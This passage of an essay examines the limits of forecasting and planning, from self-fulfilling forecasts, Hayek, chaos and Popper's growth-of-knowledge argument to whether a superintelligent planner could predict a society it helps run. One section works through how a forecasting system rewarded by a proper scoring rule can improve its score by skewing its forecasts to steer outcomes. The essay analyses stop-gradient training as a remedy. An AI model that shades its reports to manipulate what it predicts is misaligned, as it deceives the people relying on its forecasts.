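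The argument works even for contrary voters. If a forecast that a share *p* would vote yes led a share *f*(*p*) = 1 − *p* to do so, a forecast of 50 percent would still be correct. The same answer of one half was useless to SIP9000, because the bulb can only be on or off. The box behaves like an electorate with a single contrary voter. Its reaction jumps from one extreme to the other, so the theorem does not apply.

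Letting SIP9000 announce a probability would help only against some boxes. If SIP9000 announced a probability *p* that the blue bulb would light, and the box then lit it with probability 1 − *p*, an announcement of one half would be correct. But the builders could make every announcement wrong with a box that always lights whichever bulb SIP9000 rates less likely, and lights the blue one if it rates them equally likely.

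One objection to Simon's argument is that voters come in whole numbers, so an electorate's reaction to a forecast changes in jumps rather than continuously. This could matter in a committee of three. But when millions of voters each react a little differently, the jumps are usually so small that some forecast will be correct to within a few votes, a smaller error than people expect from a poll.

It is much harder to find out what *f* is. The theorem guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but a forecaster who doesn't know how people will react can't work out which one it is. People may also react by inventing something. In 1974 chemists warned that the gases in refrigerators and spray cans would damage the ozone layer. Companies looked for substitutes, and governments agreed in 1987 to cut the use of the old gases. To publish a self-consistent forecast of the damage, the chemists would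 have had to know in 1974 how well the substitutes would work and what they would cost. Popper's argument from the growth of knowledge applies to reactions too, so Grunberg and Modigliani's result doesn't refute it.

In *On the predictability of economic events*, the economist Jordan (1980) studied a model of traders who are uncertain about the future. He found that there may be no statistically correct public forecast, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecast draws on only a very narrow class of data.

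A forecast can turn out wrong because it gives traders information, even if nobody is trying to defeat it. Suppose a forecaster knows whether the harvest will be good or bad, but traders do not. If the forecaster predicts different prices for good and bad years, traders can tell which kind of year it is, and their buying and selling may then make the price the same in both. If the forecaster predicts the same price for both, traders learn nothing from the forecast, and the price may differ between good and bad years. Either way, the forecast is wrong in at least one kind of year.

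A forecaster who can try many times doesn't need to know people's reactions in advance. In *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, Kakade and Foster study players who repeat a game and choose their actions in light of a public forecast. The forecasts come from an algorithm that is roughly *calibrated*, meaning that events it gives a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. Kakade and Foster prove that the forecasts are often close to a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player would gain by changing only their own. This process could help with traffic, since drivers choose their routes every morning, but it would help much less with a referendum on independence, which a country may hold only once.

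### Several correct forecasts

Sometimes more than one forecast would come true. Suppose a government office forecasts what share *p* of a bank's customers will withdraw their savings this week. Customers worry more if they expect others to withdraw, and the share who do is

*f*(*p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

A self-consistent forecast must satisfy *p* = 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which we can rearrange as

*p*(2*p* − 1)(*p* − 1) = 0.

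So there are three correct forecasts: 0, 0.5 and 1. If the office forecasts that nobody will withdraw, nobody does, and if it forecasts that everybody will, everybody does and the bank fails. The middle forecast is unstable. If the office publishes 0.6 instead of 0.5, about 0.65 of the customers withdraw, and if it publishes 0.4, about 0.35 do. If the office then set each week's forecast to the previous week's result, its forecasts would move away from 0.5 towards 0 or 1.

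All three forecasts are perfectly accurate, so the office can't use accuracy to choose among them. Its choice determines whether the bank survives. Someone who later checked the office's record would find no errors, and couldn't tell from the record that the office had decided anything.

Ismael gives a simpler example of the same freedom, in which an oracle is asked what answer is about to appear on its screen. Any answer it displays will be true, so its knowledge can't determine which one it should display, and it may as well choose the one whose effects it likes best. She thinks human decisions are like this. When you decide to go for a walk, you predict that you will go, and the prediction usually comes true because you made it.

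### Can a scoring rule keep the forecaster honest?

When a bank's software predicts that a borrower will probably not repay a loan, the bank may charge him more interest, which makes him less likely to repay. Computer scientists call a prediction *performative* if it affects what it predicts. Much of their work concerns companies that repeatedly retrain such software on new data. If people's reactions are mild enough, the predictions converge, as the polling company's successive forecasts did.

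People who train forecasting systems often reward them with a *proper scoring rule*, such as the Brier score, where lower is better. Under such a rule, a forecaster that can't affect the outcome gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains that this no longer holds once forecasts influence events. The forecaster can then improve its score either by being more accurate or by making the outcome easier to predict.

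The referendum shows how. Suppose the polling company gets a Brier score on whether one voter, picked at random, votes yes. If it announces *p* and the true probability is *q*, its expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term on the right measures how inaccurate the forecast is, and the second how uncertain the outcome is. If *q* were fixed, the company could do nothing about the second term, and its best forecast would be *p* = *q*. But here *q* = 0.4 + 0.3*p*, and the expected score becomes

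0.4 − 0.5*p* + 0.4*p*²,

which is lowest at *p* = 0.625. So the company does best by announcing 62.5 percent, although it knows that only 58.75 percent will then vote yes. The exaggeration makes the vote slightly more one-sided and therefore easier to predict. It improves the expected score only from about 0.2449 to 0.2438, but a system trained on millions of forecasts might learn to exploit even so small an advantage. A reader of the post suggested that people may be overconfident for a similar reason. If confidence helps you succeed, it can pay to be a little more confident than the facts justify.

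In the bank example, the same scoring rule favours extreme forecasts. A forecast of 0.5 has an expected score of 0.25, while forecasts of 0 and 1 both get a perfect score of 0. The rule rewards the forecaster for removing uncertainty, and the reward is the same whether the forecast calms the customers or ruins the bank.

*Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, by Treutlein and Hudson, describes a remedy that changes the training instead of the score. Engineers usually train a system by calculating whether slightly raising or lowering its forecast *p* would improve the score, then adjusting the system in that direction. With a *stop-gradient*, they do this calculation as if the outcome's probability *q* were fixed, even though it depends on the forecast. The slope of the expected score is then 2(*p* − *q*), which is zero only when *p* = *q*. In the referendum example, training would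 settle at 57.1 percent, the honest forecast, because the system gets no credit for pushing voters in either direction.

This removes the reward for manipulation, but the forecast still affects what people do. If the system that forecasts withdrawals starts with a forecast a little below one half, this method will train it to predict that nobody will withdraw, and if it starts a little above, to predict a run that ruins the bank. The forecast will be honest in both cases. To avoid the run, somebody has to notice that there are two stable forecasts and decide which one the office should publish.

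## Which limits on prediction shrink as the planner grows stronger?

A government that keeps its forecasts secret avoids the problems that publishing them would cause, but it still has to work out what millions of people will do. Governments have often been bad at this, because they had too little information and couldn't process what they had. Some economists and philosophers took these weaknesses as signs of general limits on planning. But several of their arguments depend on how large or fast the planner is relative to the society it plans, so a superintelligence might escape them just by being bigger or faster.

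### Explaining only what is simpler

The economist Friedrich Hayek had his own reasons for doubting planners. In *The Sensory Order* (1952), he described the brain as an apparatus that sorts events into classes. He warned that developing the theory properly would require him to be a psychologist, a physiologist, a logician, a mathematician, a physicist and a philosopher, and that he was none of these.

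Hayek argued that a sorting apparatus has to be more complex than the things it sorts. A machine that sorts parcels by ten yes-or-no features, for example, needs a different internal state for each of the 2^10 = 1,024 possible kinds of parcel, although any one parcel has only ten features. He concluded that a mind can fully explain only things simpler than itself, and so can never fully explain itself. On the usual reading of his book, which *Beyond Complexity* (2011) summarizes, a mind can give only an "explanation of the principle" for more complex things. A biologist can explain in this way how natural selection produces new species, but she can't predict which ones will live in the Amazon in a million years.

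Hayek's claim about a mind explaining itself overlaps with the limits on self-prediction that Popper and Wolpert tried to prove. The rest of his claim is that a mind can fully explain only things less complex than itself. A human planner with one brain falls far short of that condition in a country of millions, but a machine more complex than all their brains together would meet it. Such a machine may be impossible to build, but Hayek's argument gives no reason to think so. A planner may not need one anyway, because it rarely has to explain a society in full. To forecast how much bread a city will eat next week, it can ignore nearly everything people there are thinking.

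Oliva's *The Road to Servomechanisms* examines how much Hayek's ideas about complexity owed to cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. One of the best-known results in that field is the law of requisite variety, which the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published in 1956. By "variety" Ashby meant the number of different states something can be in. Under his law, roughly, a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it has to counter.

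Take a helmsman whose ship may drift off course by any whole number of degrees from 0 to 9. If he can correct by either 0 or 5 degrees, the best he can do is leave small drifts alone and take 5 degrees off the large ones. The ship will still be off course by anything from 0 to 4 degrees. With *D* possible disturbances and *R* possible responses, the number of different outcomes *O* that he has to put up with is

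*O* ≥ *D* / *R*,

which here is 10 / 2 = 5. To hold the ship exactly on course he needs *R* = 10, one correction for each drift. The formula assumes that the same response to two different disturbances always leads to different results, as it does here.

A planner with more possible responses than there are disturbances easily satisfies Ashby's law. It may still choose the wrong response, because the law is only a minimum requirement for control. But neither Ashby's law nor Hayek's claim shows that planning a society is impossible for a planner far more complex than everything else in it.

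### Knowledge that nobody has in one place

Hayek's more famous argument, from his 1945 article "The Use of Knowledge in Society", is harder to overcome. He pointed out that no single person has all the facts an economy depends on. A shipping agent, for example, makes his living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it without having to know why. Hayek thought a central planner could not replace the price system, because the planner would need the knowledge that prices let everyone else do without.

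The knowledge causes trouble for a planner in three ways.

- It is dispersed. Millions of people each know a little, and much of it is out of date by next week.
- It is often tacit, meaning that people can't put it into words. A baker can feel when dough is ready but may be unable to say how he knows.
- The market process partly creates it. People find out what they want, and which way of making it is cheapest, by trying things and competing. In a 1968 lecture Hayek called competition a "discovery procedure".

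A planner with more computing power can make larger plans. The statistician Cosma Shalizi pointed out in 2012 that with standard methods, the computing needed grows roughly as the number of variables to the power 3.5. A plan with ten times as many products therefore takes about 3,000 times as much computing, which a planner with 3,000 times as much computing power could do. The Polish economist Oskar Lange, who had argued with Hayek in the 1930s, was far too optimistic when he wrote in the 1960s that computers had settled the matter because a planner could now solve all the equations of an economy in under a second. Hayek's own argument did not depend on the difficulty of the calculation. He said that if a planner already had all the relevant information, what remained would be a matter of logic.

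Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that AI weakens Hayek's case for leaving decisions to people on the spot, because it can put local know-how into a form that others can store and transfer, and can process much more information in one place. Phones, payment systems and sensors already record many of the facts that Hayek thought only the person on the spot could know. Tacit knowledge is also a smaller obstacle than it used to be. Programs learn to recognise faces from examples, even though nobody can write down how to recognise a friend's face. A program with enough films and temperature readings from bakeries could probably learn when dough is ready.

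On the other side, Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela argue in *On the Feasibility of Technosocialism* (2023) that people who want computers to plan the economy mistake Hayek's problem for a computing problem. In their view, the necessary knowledge arises only when owners buy and sell at real prices, so a planner who abolished markets would lose that knowledge too. Large companies such as Amazon plan on an enormous scale with good software, but they rely on prices set by other people's trading.

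Boettke and Candela are right that more sensors can't record what hasn't happened. In 1990 no database contained the price people would pay for a smartphone. But a planner could get some of this knowledge without private owners, by selling a new product at different prices in different towns and comparing sales. It might skip some of these trials, since language models can already predict fairly well how people will respond in experiments that somebody else has designed. Somebody would still have to think of the smartphone. If the planner thought of it first, it would have made the discovery itself, as with the wheel.

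Most of Hayek's argument depends on the planner being weak. Collecting scattered facts, learning unspoken skills and calculating a plan all get easier as the planner grows stronger. People may still hide what they know, as Soviet factory managers did when they understated what their factories could produce to get easier targets. But no planner, however strong, can collect knowledge that nobody has created yet, and on this point Hayek's argument is the same as Popper's.

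### How chaos limits forecasts

Popper had another reason for thinking that perfect knowledge of natural laws would not be enough for prediction. To predict the future to a given accuracy, a forecaster has to ask how accurately to measure the present. According to Maynard Smith's review in the London Review of Books, Popper thought this question had no answer, and relied on a result by the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard.

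In 1898 Hadamard studied a particle sliding without friction on a surface that curves like a saddle everywhere and has funnels leading off to infinity. Some paths stay in the middle of the surface forever, and others disappear down a funnel. Hadamard showed that every path that stays has escaping paths arbitrarily close to it. So if a particle is on a path that stays, a physicist who measures its starting direction with any error, however small, can't tell whether it will ever escape.

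Maynard Smith, who agreed with Popper here, noted that he would now refer to the mathematics of *chaos*, in which tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. But Hadamard's result is about what happens over an unlimited time. If the forecaster wants to know where the particle will be in ten minutes, Popper's question usually does have an answer. Suppose a small error grows exponentially, so that after a time *t* it has become δe^(λ*t*). The forecast stays useful until the error reaches the largest size that the forecaster can accept, at the time

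*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Here *T* is the forecast horizon, or how far ahead the forecaster can predict. δ is the error in the first measurement, Δ is the largest acceptable error, and ln is the natural logarithm. λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow. Its inverse, 1/λ, is the *Lyapunov time*, during which an error grows by a factor of about 2.7.

Because of the logarithm, better measurement helps very little. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Then λ = ln 2 / 2, or about 0.35 per day. A meteorologist who measures the present a thousand times more precisely divides δ by 1,000, which adds

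ln(1,000) / 0.35 ≈ 20 days

to the horizon. It is easy to check, because a thousand is about ten doublings and each takes two days. If she improves her instruments a thousandfold again, she gains another 20 days.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) tests this with a simple rule: square a number, subtract 1.9, and repeat once a second. Starting from 0.5, the results jump between −2 and 2 without settling into a pattern. If the starting value is wrong by a ten-billionth (in metres, about the width of an atom), the forecast fails after roughly 49 seconds. With a million times more precision, it lasts 74 seconds. Physicists think nothing smaller than the Planck length, about 10^−35 metres, can be measured. Even with that precision, the forecast would last only about three times as long as the first.

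### Pinball and the weather

In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, published an investigation of what chaos implies for a superintelligence. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) worked out one case in detail, that of a ball bouncing without friction between three round disks, each with a radius *R* of 2 centimetres and at least *L* = 5 centimetres from the others.

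Suppose two balls travel side by side towards a disk, a tiny distance *d* apart. They hit its curved surface at slightly different places, where it slopes at slightly different angles. The angles differ by at least *d*/*R*, and since each ball bounces off as if from a mirror, their paths afterwards differ by at least twice that. By the time they have travelled the distance *L* to the next disk, the gap between them is at least

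(2*L*/*R*) × *d* = 5*d*.

After twelve bounces, the gap between the two balls has grown by a factor of at least 5^12, or about 244 million. A gap the width of an atom becomes at least 2.4 centimetres, which is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball may hit the next disk in the middle while the other misses it. Measuring the position more precisely wouldn't help, because Heisenberg's limit would then make the ball's speed so uncertain that the forecast would fail after about as many bounces. Heninger allows that a superintelligence with better cameras might predict the ball better than people can after eight bounces, but it couldn't predict the thirteenth bounce either.

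Heninger and Johnson (2023) conclude in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that some tasks have a "low ceiling", meaning that even an unlimited intelligence can't do them well. They report that weather simulations are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate.

The weather may be harder to forecast than the formula implies. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* cites research concluding that local forecasts will never reach beyond 15 or 16 days, however good the data. The usual explanation is that small-scale errors grow faster than large-scale ones. A mistake about a single cloud can spread in an hour, while a mistake about a whole storm system takes days. So each improvement in precision extends the forecast by less than the one before. If successive improvements added 8 days, then 4, then 2, and so on, the total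 would never reach 16.

Some machine-learning results seem more encouraging. Gilpin (2023) compared 24 forecasting methods on 135 chaotic systems, each with only a few variables, and found that the best gave accurate predictions for up to two dozen Lyapunov times. Over that period an average error grows by a factor of about 26 billion, so these must be exceptionally favourable cases. *How chaotic is chaos?*, a blog post about exaggerated claims in this field, calls any claim of accuracy beyond a single Lyapunov time dubious. That seems too strict, because by the formula a forecaster with a perfect model and an initial error of one part in a million can predict for more than eleven Lyapunov times before the error reaches one part in ten. But a trained model is imperfect and adds new errors at every step.

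Averages are often still predictable in chaotic systems. July in London will probably be warmer than January, even though nobody can say whether it will rain there on a given day next July. Heninger and Johnson accept that averages can be predicted in simple systems, and they expect a superintelligence to predict them better than we do. But they warn that in some chaotic systems the averages also change unpredictably, so nobody can forecast them.

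Societies may well be like that, but nobody has measured a Lyapunov exponent for one. Some small events do seem to have had huge effects. In June 1914 Archduke Franz Ferdinand's driver took a wrong turning in Sarajevo and stopped close to the man who then shot the Archduke. If the driver had known the route, the First World War might not have begun that summer. It might also have begun a little later over something else, in which case the wrong turning changed the date more than the outcome. A superintelligence would have trouble working out which is true, because it couldn't run 1914 again.

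Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain could protect people from a superintelligence, because it would be harder to manipulate someone whose responses it can't predict. They say that single neurons can behave chaotically, but that it isn't known how far this affects a whole brain. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of their post, *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, replied that people already manipulate one another easily. That is a good objection, because a swindler can use a story that most people fall for without knowing his victim's every thought.

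### Computations that have no shortcut

Even a planner with perfect measurements has to calculate the result, and for some processes there may be no quicker way than to go through every step. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls such processes "computationally irreducible". His favourite example starts with a row of white squares with one black square in the middle. The colour of each square in the next row depends on the colours of the square directly above it and that square's two neighbours.

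1. If the left neighbour is black, make the new square black only if the other two are both white.
2. If the left neighbour is white, make the new square black if at least one of the other two is black.

The rule is simple, but the squares down the middle soon look random. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize to anyone who could settle whether there is a fast way to find the colour of, say, the billionth square. He suspects there isn't, but has no proof. Computer scientists proved in the 1960s that some problems need long calculations whatever program you use, though it is usually very hard to show that a particular problem is one of them.

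A planner can't skip steps when it predicts a process that has no shortcut, but it can still simulate the process faster than it happens. A simulation that runs a thousand times faster than a society will cover a year in about nine hours. If every step needs the result of the one before, more machines won't help, so the planner needs faster ones. This limit therefore depends on how fast the planner is compared with what it predicts. People think slowly compared with computers, so a society full of computers as fast as the planner's would be harder to stay ahead of than a human one.

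A related difficulty for planning is that the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of decisions. A government that makes one yes-or-no decision a day has more possible plans for the next 300 days than there are atoms in the observable universe. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a computer that examines a thousand times as many positions sees only about two turns further ahead.

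*Limits of the Technological Singularity* measured the value of such extra searching by running the chess program Stockfish on 100 positions from the middle of a game. Once the program had examined about half a million positions, doubling the search changed its choice of move only about 5 percent of the time. The paper concludes that superintelligent machines may be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning.

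But according to the same paper, another program, AlphaZero, decisively beat Stockfish in a match of 1,000 games while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second. It won because it had learned to judge positions better, so it spent less time on bad moves. The experiment shows that one program gains little from searching further, but it provides hardly any evidence about how much a better program could gain. A small advantage may also be enough to win most games. By the paper's estimate, a player who finds a better move only 5 percent of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60 to 70 percent of games.

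### How far are people from the limits?

Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that prediction has real limits and thinks no single plan can take every possibility into account. But he points out that this doesn't imply people are anywhere near those limits. Human intelligence is also limited by things unrelated to how predictable the world is, such as the width of the birth canal and the energy that a brain uses. It would be an odd coincidence if extra intelligence stopped being useful at exactly the human level.

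Sotala also cites as evidence the forecasting tournaments that Tetlock studied, in which superforecasters were more accurate about events 300 days away than other forecasters were about events 100 days away. They probably didn't do this by considering vastly more factors, since some of them spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts. A machine could handle thousands of causes and steps at once, whereas research that Sotala cites found that people can imagine only about three causes and six steps when they work out in their heads how something will develop.

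This evidence covers only the short-range questions on which superforecasters do well. Sotala also reports that experts become good only in fields where they quickly learn whether they were right, such as weather forecasting, and not in stockbroking or intelligence analysis. An AI system that forecast the effects of a new constitution would, like a person, have to wait decades to learn how accurate it was. Sotala replies that it could learn a great deal from records of what people have already done. Those records would help it less in predicting how people will respond to something new than in predicting how they respond to familiar things.

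Even so, his main point seems right. A chess master can't plan a whole game before the first move, yet he beats a beginner every time. Sotala expects that a superintelligence would also keep revising its plans, and do it faster than its human opponents. It might fail to predict a shock such as a terrorist attack but still predict better than anyone what governments would do the next day. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* makes a similar argument. It gives hard sudoku puzzles as an example of something mathematically equivalent to a chaotic system, and many people can solve those.

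Heninger's own example of pinball supports Sotala's argument. Heninger notes that professional players keep the ball away from the disks and score most of their points by catching it and sending it up ramps, where its path is predictable. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *You can't predict a game of pinball* objected that the calculation doesn't establish a limit on anyone's skill at the game, because the imaginary table has no player. Heninger's proof that nobody can predict the ball for more than twelve bounces doesn't show how well someone can play without predicting it.

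The distant future may be the main exception to Sotala's optimism. AI Impacts describes an argument by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman that skill matters more for short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible, than for long-term ones, where the best anyone can do is follow rules of thumb. If they are right, a superintelligence would have a large advantage over a government in planning the next month but a much smaller one in planning the next century.

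### What a thousandfold improvement is worth

The limits differ greatly in how much a planner gains by becoming a thousand times better in the relevant way.

| Limit | What the planner gains |
|---|---|
| Being simpler than the society | Everything, once it is complex enough |
| Having too few responses | Everything, once it has one for each disturbance |
| Collecting and processing dispersed facts | Nearly everything, if people can't hide them |
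| Calculations with no shortcut | Results a thousand times sooner |
| Searching through possible chess moves | About two turns, or more with better judgement |
| Chaos, if errors double every two days | About 20 days, until it reaches a physical limit |
| Knowledge that nobody has created yet | Nothing, unless it makes the discovery itself |

The limits in the first three rows can disappear. Someone who opposes central planning only because no office could ever collect all the facts should be prepared to change their mind if a machine can. With the limits in the next three rows, a better planner can predict further ahead, but there is always some date beyond which it can't predict. With chaos, the planner may have to improve enormously to predict even a few weeks further.

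Unlike the other limits, the one in the last row doesn't reliably shrink as the planner grows stronger. A stronger planner may make a discovery sooner than people would have, but then the planner and everyone else can use the result to look for further discoveries, which the planner hasn't foreseen either.

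## Can a superintelligence predict a society that it helps to run?

Popper's proof concerned a predictor's "own future results", as quoted in Naimisha Forest. In 1957 the word "own" hardly mattered, because humans did both the forecasting and the discovering. A superintelligence might forecast discoveries that humans are going to make, or it might make the important discoveries itself, and Popper's argument gives different answers in these two cases. Neither he nor his critics worked them out, so the analysis below extends their arguments.

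The superintelligence, S, and the human population, H, both accumulate ideas over time. K_S(t) is everything S has thought of by year t, and K_H(t) is everything people have thought of by then.

Suppose a country needs an energy policy for the next fifty years. It burns gas now and is deciding whether to build twenty nuclear reactors, a few at a time. In year 12, somebody will discover a cheap catalyst that makes liquid fuel from air, water and sunlight, and after that hardly anyone will want a new reactor. Whether S can forecast the country's energy supply depends on who makes this discovery and what S does before then.

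### Watching in silence

Suppose first that human chemists will find the catalyst, that S already knows about it, and that S only watches. It publishes nothing and advises nobody. Popper's statement 2, that we cannot predict the growth of our own knowledge, still holds for H. But S is in the position of the professor who already has the exam answers. The condition is

K_H(t) ⊆ K_S(0) for every t up to 50,

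which means that S has already thought of everything that people will think of during the fifty years.

S can then include the catalyst in its forecast and expect fuel prices to fall in the second decade, builders to abandon some half-finished reactors, and countries that export gas to lose much of their income. Statement 3, that nobody can predict the course of history, no longer follows for S. S may still get much wrong, because chaos and hidden facts limit it as they limit everyone. It also has to predict when the chemists will succeed, and knowing the answer to their problem doesn't tell it that. If they take five years longer than S expects, the country may finish several more reactors. But none of these difficulties comes from the growth of knowledge in the way Popper described.

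The condition is harder to meet than it looks, because people also act on false ideas. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a follower of Popper, gave Joe Walker an example in *Against Bayesianism*. Someone forecasting energy production in 1900 would have left out nuclear power, since nobody knew that radioactivity could supply energy. If somebody had told him about it, he might have predicted that people would burn much less coal and oil after about 1950, and so that carbon dioxide would not build up in the air. He would still have been wrong, because he would not have foreseen the environmental movement that turned people against nuclear energy. Deutsch regards that movement as a mistake. Whether or not Deutsch is right, the forecaster needed to foresee the movement's ideas, and knowing more physics would not have helped. S therefore has to have thought of people's future errors as well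 as their future discoveries, which is why K_H(t) has to include both.

S also needs to know that it hasn't missed anything. Ismael makes a similar point about physics. A predictor inside the world could go on collecting facts for ever without being able to tell whether it had them all, and one more fact might change the result. In the energy example, a drilling crew might strike a huge natural store of hydrogen in rock that nobody has surveyed. S can't find that hydrogen by reasoning alone, because someone has to drill for it. So a superintelligence would come closer to meeting the condition for discoveries that people make by reasoning from known facts than for those they make by looking somewhere new.

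A planner can't stay silent for long, since its job is to direct the society. But the silent forecast is still useful as a baseline, because S has to work out what will happen if it does nothing before it recommends anything. S is better placed to answer that question than any other.

### Acting on what it learns

Now suppose that the government follows S's advice. In year 0, S concludes from what it knows that the best plan is to build all twenty reactors, and it forecasts that they will supply 60 percent of the country's energy in year 50. In year 12, S itself discovers the catalyst while studying an enzyme in the human liver. It advises the government to cancel the remaining reactors, and the government does. The forecast for year 50 turns out to be badly wrong because S made a discovery and correctly changed its advice.

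S would have had to know about the catalyst in year 0 to get the forecast right. But predicting a discovery in full means making it, so S would have had the catalyst in year 0 and would have recommended a different plan. Whatever S discovered next could have upset that plan too. What happens to H now depends on K_S(t), which contains ideas that were not in K_S(0). Statement 2 is therefore true again, with S taking humanity's place in Popper's argument. This holds however far S surpasses humans, because S has to foresee its own discoveries.

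S did make one correct prediction, that *if* the country built twenty reactors, they would supply 60 percent of its energy. Popper always allowed conditional predictions like this.

The forecast fails because S keeps making discoveries and also acts on them or shares them. Takács points out that a predictor that affects its subject has to predict itself. S could have done this reliably if it had stopped learning in year 0 and simply carried out its plan, so its influence over the society is not enough to explain the failure. Learning is not enough either, because discoveries that S never acted on or told anyone about would not have affected the reactors.

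Making S stronger can even make its forecasts of the society worse. Suppose S makes discoveries that upset its plans at random, once every 25 years on average. The probability that it makes none in T years is then

P(none) = e^(−T/25),

which for fifty years is e^(−2), or about 14 percent. The plan has an even chance of surviving for about 17 years. If engineers improve S so that it makes such discoveries ten times as often, the plan has an even chance of surviving for only about 21 months. Chaos is different, because there a better forecaster always gains something, even if it is only a few days. The calculation is very rough, and it assumes that S never starts to run out of things to find. But it does show that a more inventive planner may have to revise its plans more often, and so be less able to say in year 0 what it will be doing in year 50.

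S might offer probabilities instead of certain predictions. In a passage from *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), reproduced in noah's notes' *The Unknowable Future*, Deutsch claims that where new knowledge will matter significantly, no good explanation can predict the outcome "or the probability of an outcome". This seems too strong. If S has found a way to halve the price of some fuel in four of the last ten decades, it can reasonably give a probability of roughly 40 percent to doing so in the next. It has much less basis for estimating how likely its next fuel is to need platinum, which a few countries mine, rather than iron, which is almost everywhere. That detail could decide which countries become rich, and a record of past price cuts contains hardly any information about it.

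### Not learning, or not acting

Since the trouble comes from learning and acting together, S could avoid it by giving up one of them.

From year 0, S could stop learning and only apply what it already knew. This would be hard because S would still have to watch the society in order to run it, and people often make discoveries while watching for something else. Henri Becquerel, for example, discovered radioactivity in 1896 when he developed photographic plates that he had left in a drawer with a uranium salt. If S monitored every power station in the country, it would see many odd readings and would have to avoid trying to explain them.

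People would also go on learning. This wouldn't matter as long as they found only things S had already thought of. But S would be helping them with advice and cheap energy, and sooner or later they would discover something it hadn't thought of. After that, the country's future would depend on human discoveries that S could not foresee. To keep its forecasts reliable, S would have to stop people's inquiries as well as its own.

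Deutsch told Walker that people in a society that never changes can predict its future, but only if it survives. They can expect their great-great-grandchildren to suffer from the same diseases they do. People in a society that keeps creating knowledge, he said, cannot predict its future even if it survives. He also said that nearly every past civilisation was static until nature or other people destroyed it, and that a little more knowledge of hygiene or irrigation would have saved it. Creating too much scientific knowledge, he said, has never destroyed a civilisation.

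On this account, an S that stopped learning would make its forecasts more reliable but leave the society less able to survive a shock. However, the record Deutsch appeals to is short where it matters most, since people have had nuclear weapons for less than a century. In the encyclopedia essay *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) points out that our species has survived volcanoes and meteors for tens of thousands of years, and he expects the greatest dangers to come from technologies that people have yet to develop. If he is right, a pause in learning might be safer than Deutsch thinks, and it would make the future easier to forecast whether he is right or not.

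Alternatively, S could keep learning but commit not to act on anything it learns after year 0. When it finds the catalyst in year 12, it says nothing, and the country goes on building reactors. The forecast of 60 percent comes true, but people lose everything they could have done with cheap fuel.

To predict whether it would keep such a promise, S would have to predict its own behaviour, and it would have the most reason to break the promise after discovering something very valuable. The surest way to hold S to the promise would be to hand the plan to a much simpler program and leave S without any controls. But then the simple program would run the country's energy supply, and S would be a silent observer again. S could probably forecast the program's actions very well, but it could not step in when the program made a stupid mistake.

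A plan fixed in year 0 also has to deal with situations that nobody could have described then. If people invent a machine in year 30 that uses enormous amounts of electricity, the plan may cover it only by a general instruction such as "meet all reasonable demand". Somebody has to decide what is reasonable, but S has promised not to use what it has learned since year 0.

Smaller commitments work much better. S could guarantee the price of electricity for ten years and leave its other decisions open. A factory owner could then plan around the price, and S could still use the catalyst as long as it kept the price where it promised. Such a promise makes one feature of the future predictable and leaves the rest as uncertain as before. Governments do something similar when they promise a pension or sign a long contract.

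### A faster copy

S could also run a copy of itself at high speed to find out what it will do. Bostrom imagines a human mind running on a computer fast enough to live through a year in an hour. At that speed, a copy of S would reach the catalyst after twelve hours and get through fifty years of thinking in about two days.

But then the copy has made the discovery twelve years early. If it reports the discovery, S will use it at once, and the history the copy predicted won't happen. If it doesn't, it is in the same position toward S and H together as a silent observer is toward H alone. Its forecast may then be good, but S learns nothing from it. So a fast copy can predict a slower S only as long as S doesn't benefit from the prediction, which defeats the purpose of running the copy.

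Speed matters more in some puzzles about prediction than in others. As Ismael notes, Scriven's version, in which the subject works out the forecast for himself, depends on who can calculate faster. But speed didn't help SIP9000, because it had to reveal its forecast to the box, and a copy that reports to its planner is in the same position. The planner can make the copy's forecast wrong without being contrary, just by preferring a better plan when it hears of one.

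The copy may not be able to reach the discovery anyway. S found the catalyst by studying a liver enzyme, and needed the results of real experiments to do it. The copy can reproduce S's reasoning, but it has to invent the results of experiments that nobody has done, unless it can calculate them from laws it already knows. It may be able to calculate the results of some chemistry experiments, but not what a survey of the ocean floor would find.

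The copy also doesn't remove unforeseen discoveries from the system as a whole. After two days the copy has fifty years' worth of new ideas, and if it keeps running it will have more by the end of the week. Popper said his proof covered groups of predictors that work together, and S and its copy are such a group. They can decide which of them makes a discovery and when, but neither can have it before one of them makes it.

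### Features that discoveries leave alone

S could limit its forecasts to things that its discoveries won't change, some of which are easy to find. For example, S can predict that people will want light at night in year 50, but not what will provide it.

Forecasters can easily misjudge which features are safe to treat as fixed. In a review of Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity*, Berry (2011) retells a story about colour television in the 1970s, when the red in the picture depended on europium, a rare element. A friend of Deutsch's argued that society would split into those who could afford such a television and those who could not. He was right about europium, but he assumed that screens would always need it, and engineers later developed other colour displays, such as liquid crystals. S might likewise treat the country's need for copper cable as fixed.

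Deutsch told Walker that nobody can know which parts of the future will depend on new knowledge. Even a forecast of Mars's orbit assumes that nobody will want to move the planet and learn how. He didn't conclude that such forecasts are useless. Human life would have to change drastically before anyone could move Mars, whereas people are already changing the atmosphere, so we have good reason to trust a forecast of the orbit more than one of the atmosphere.

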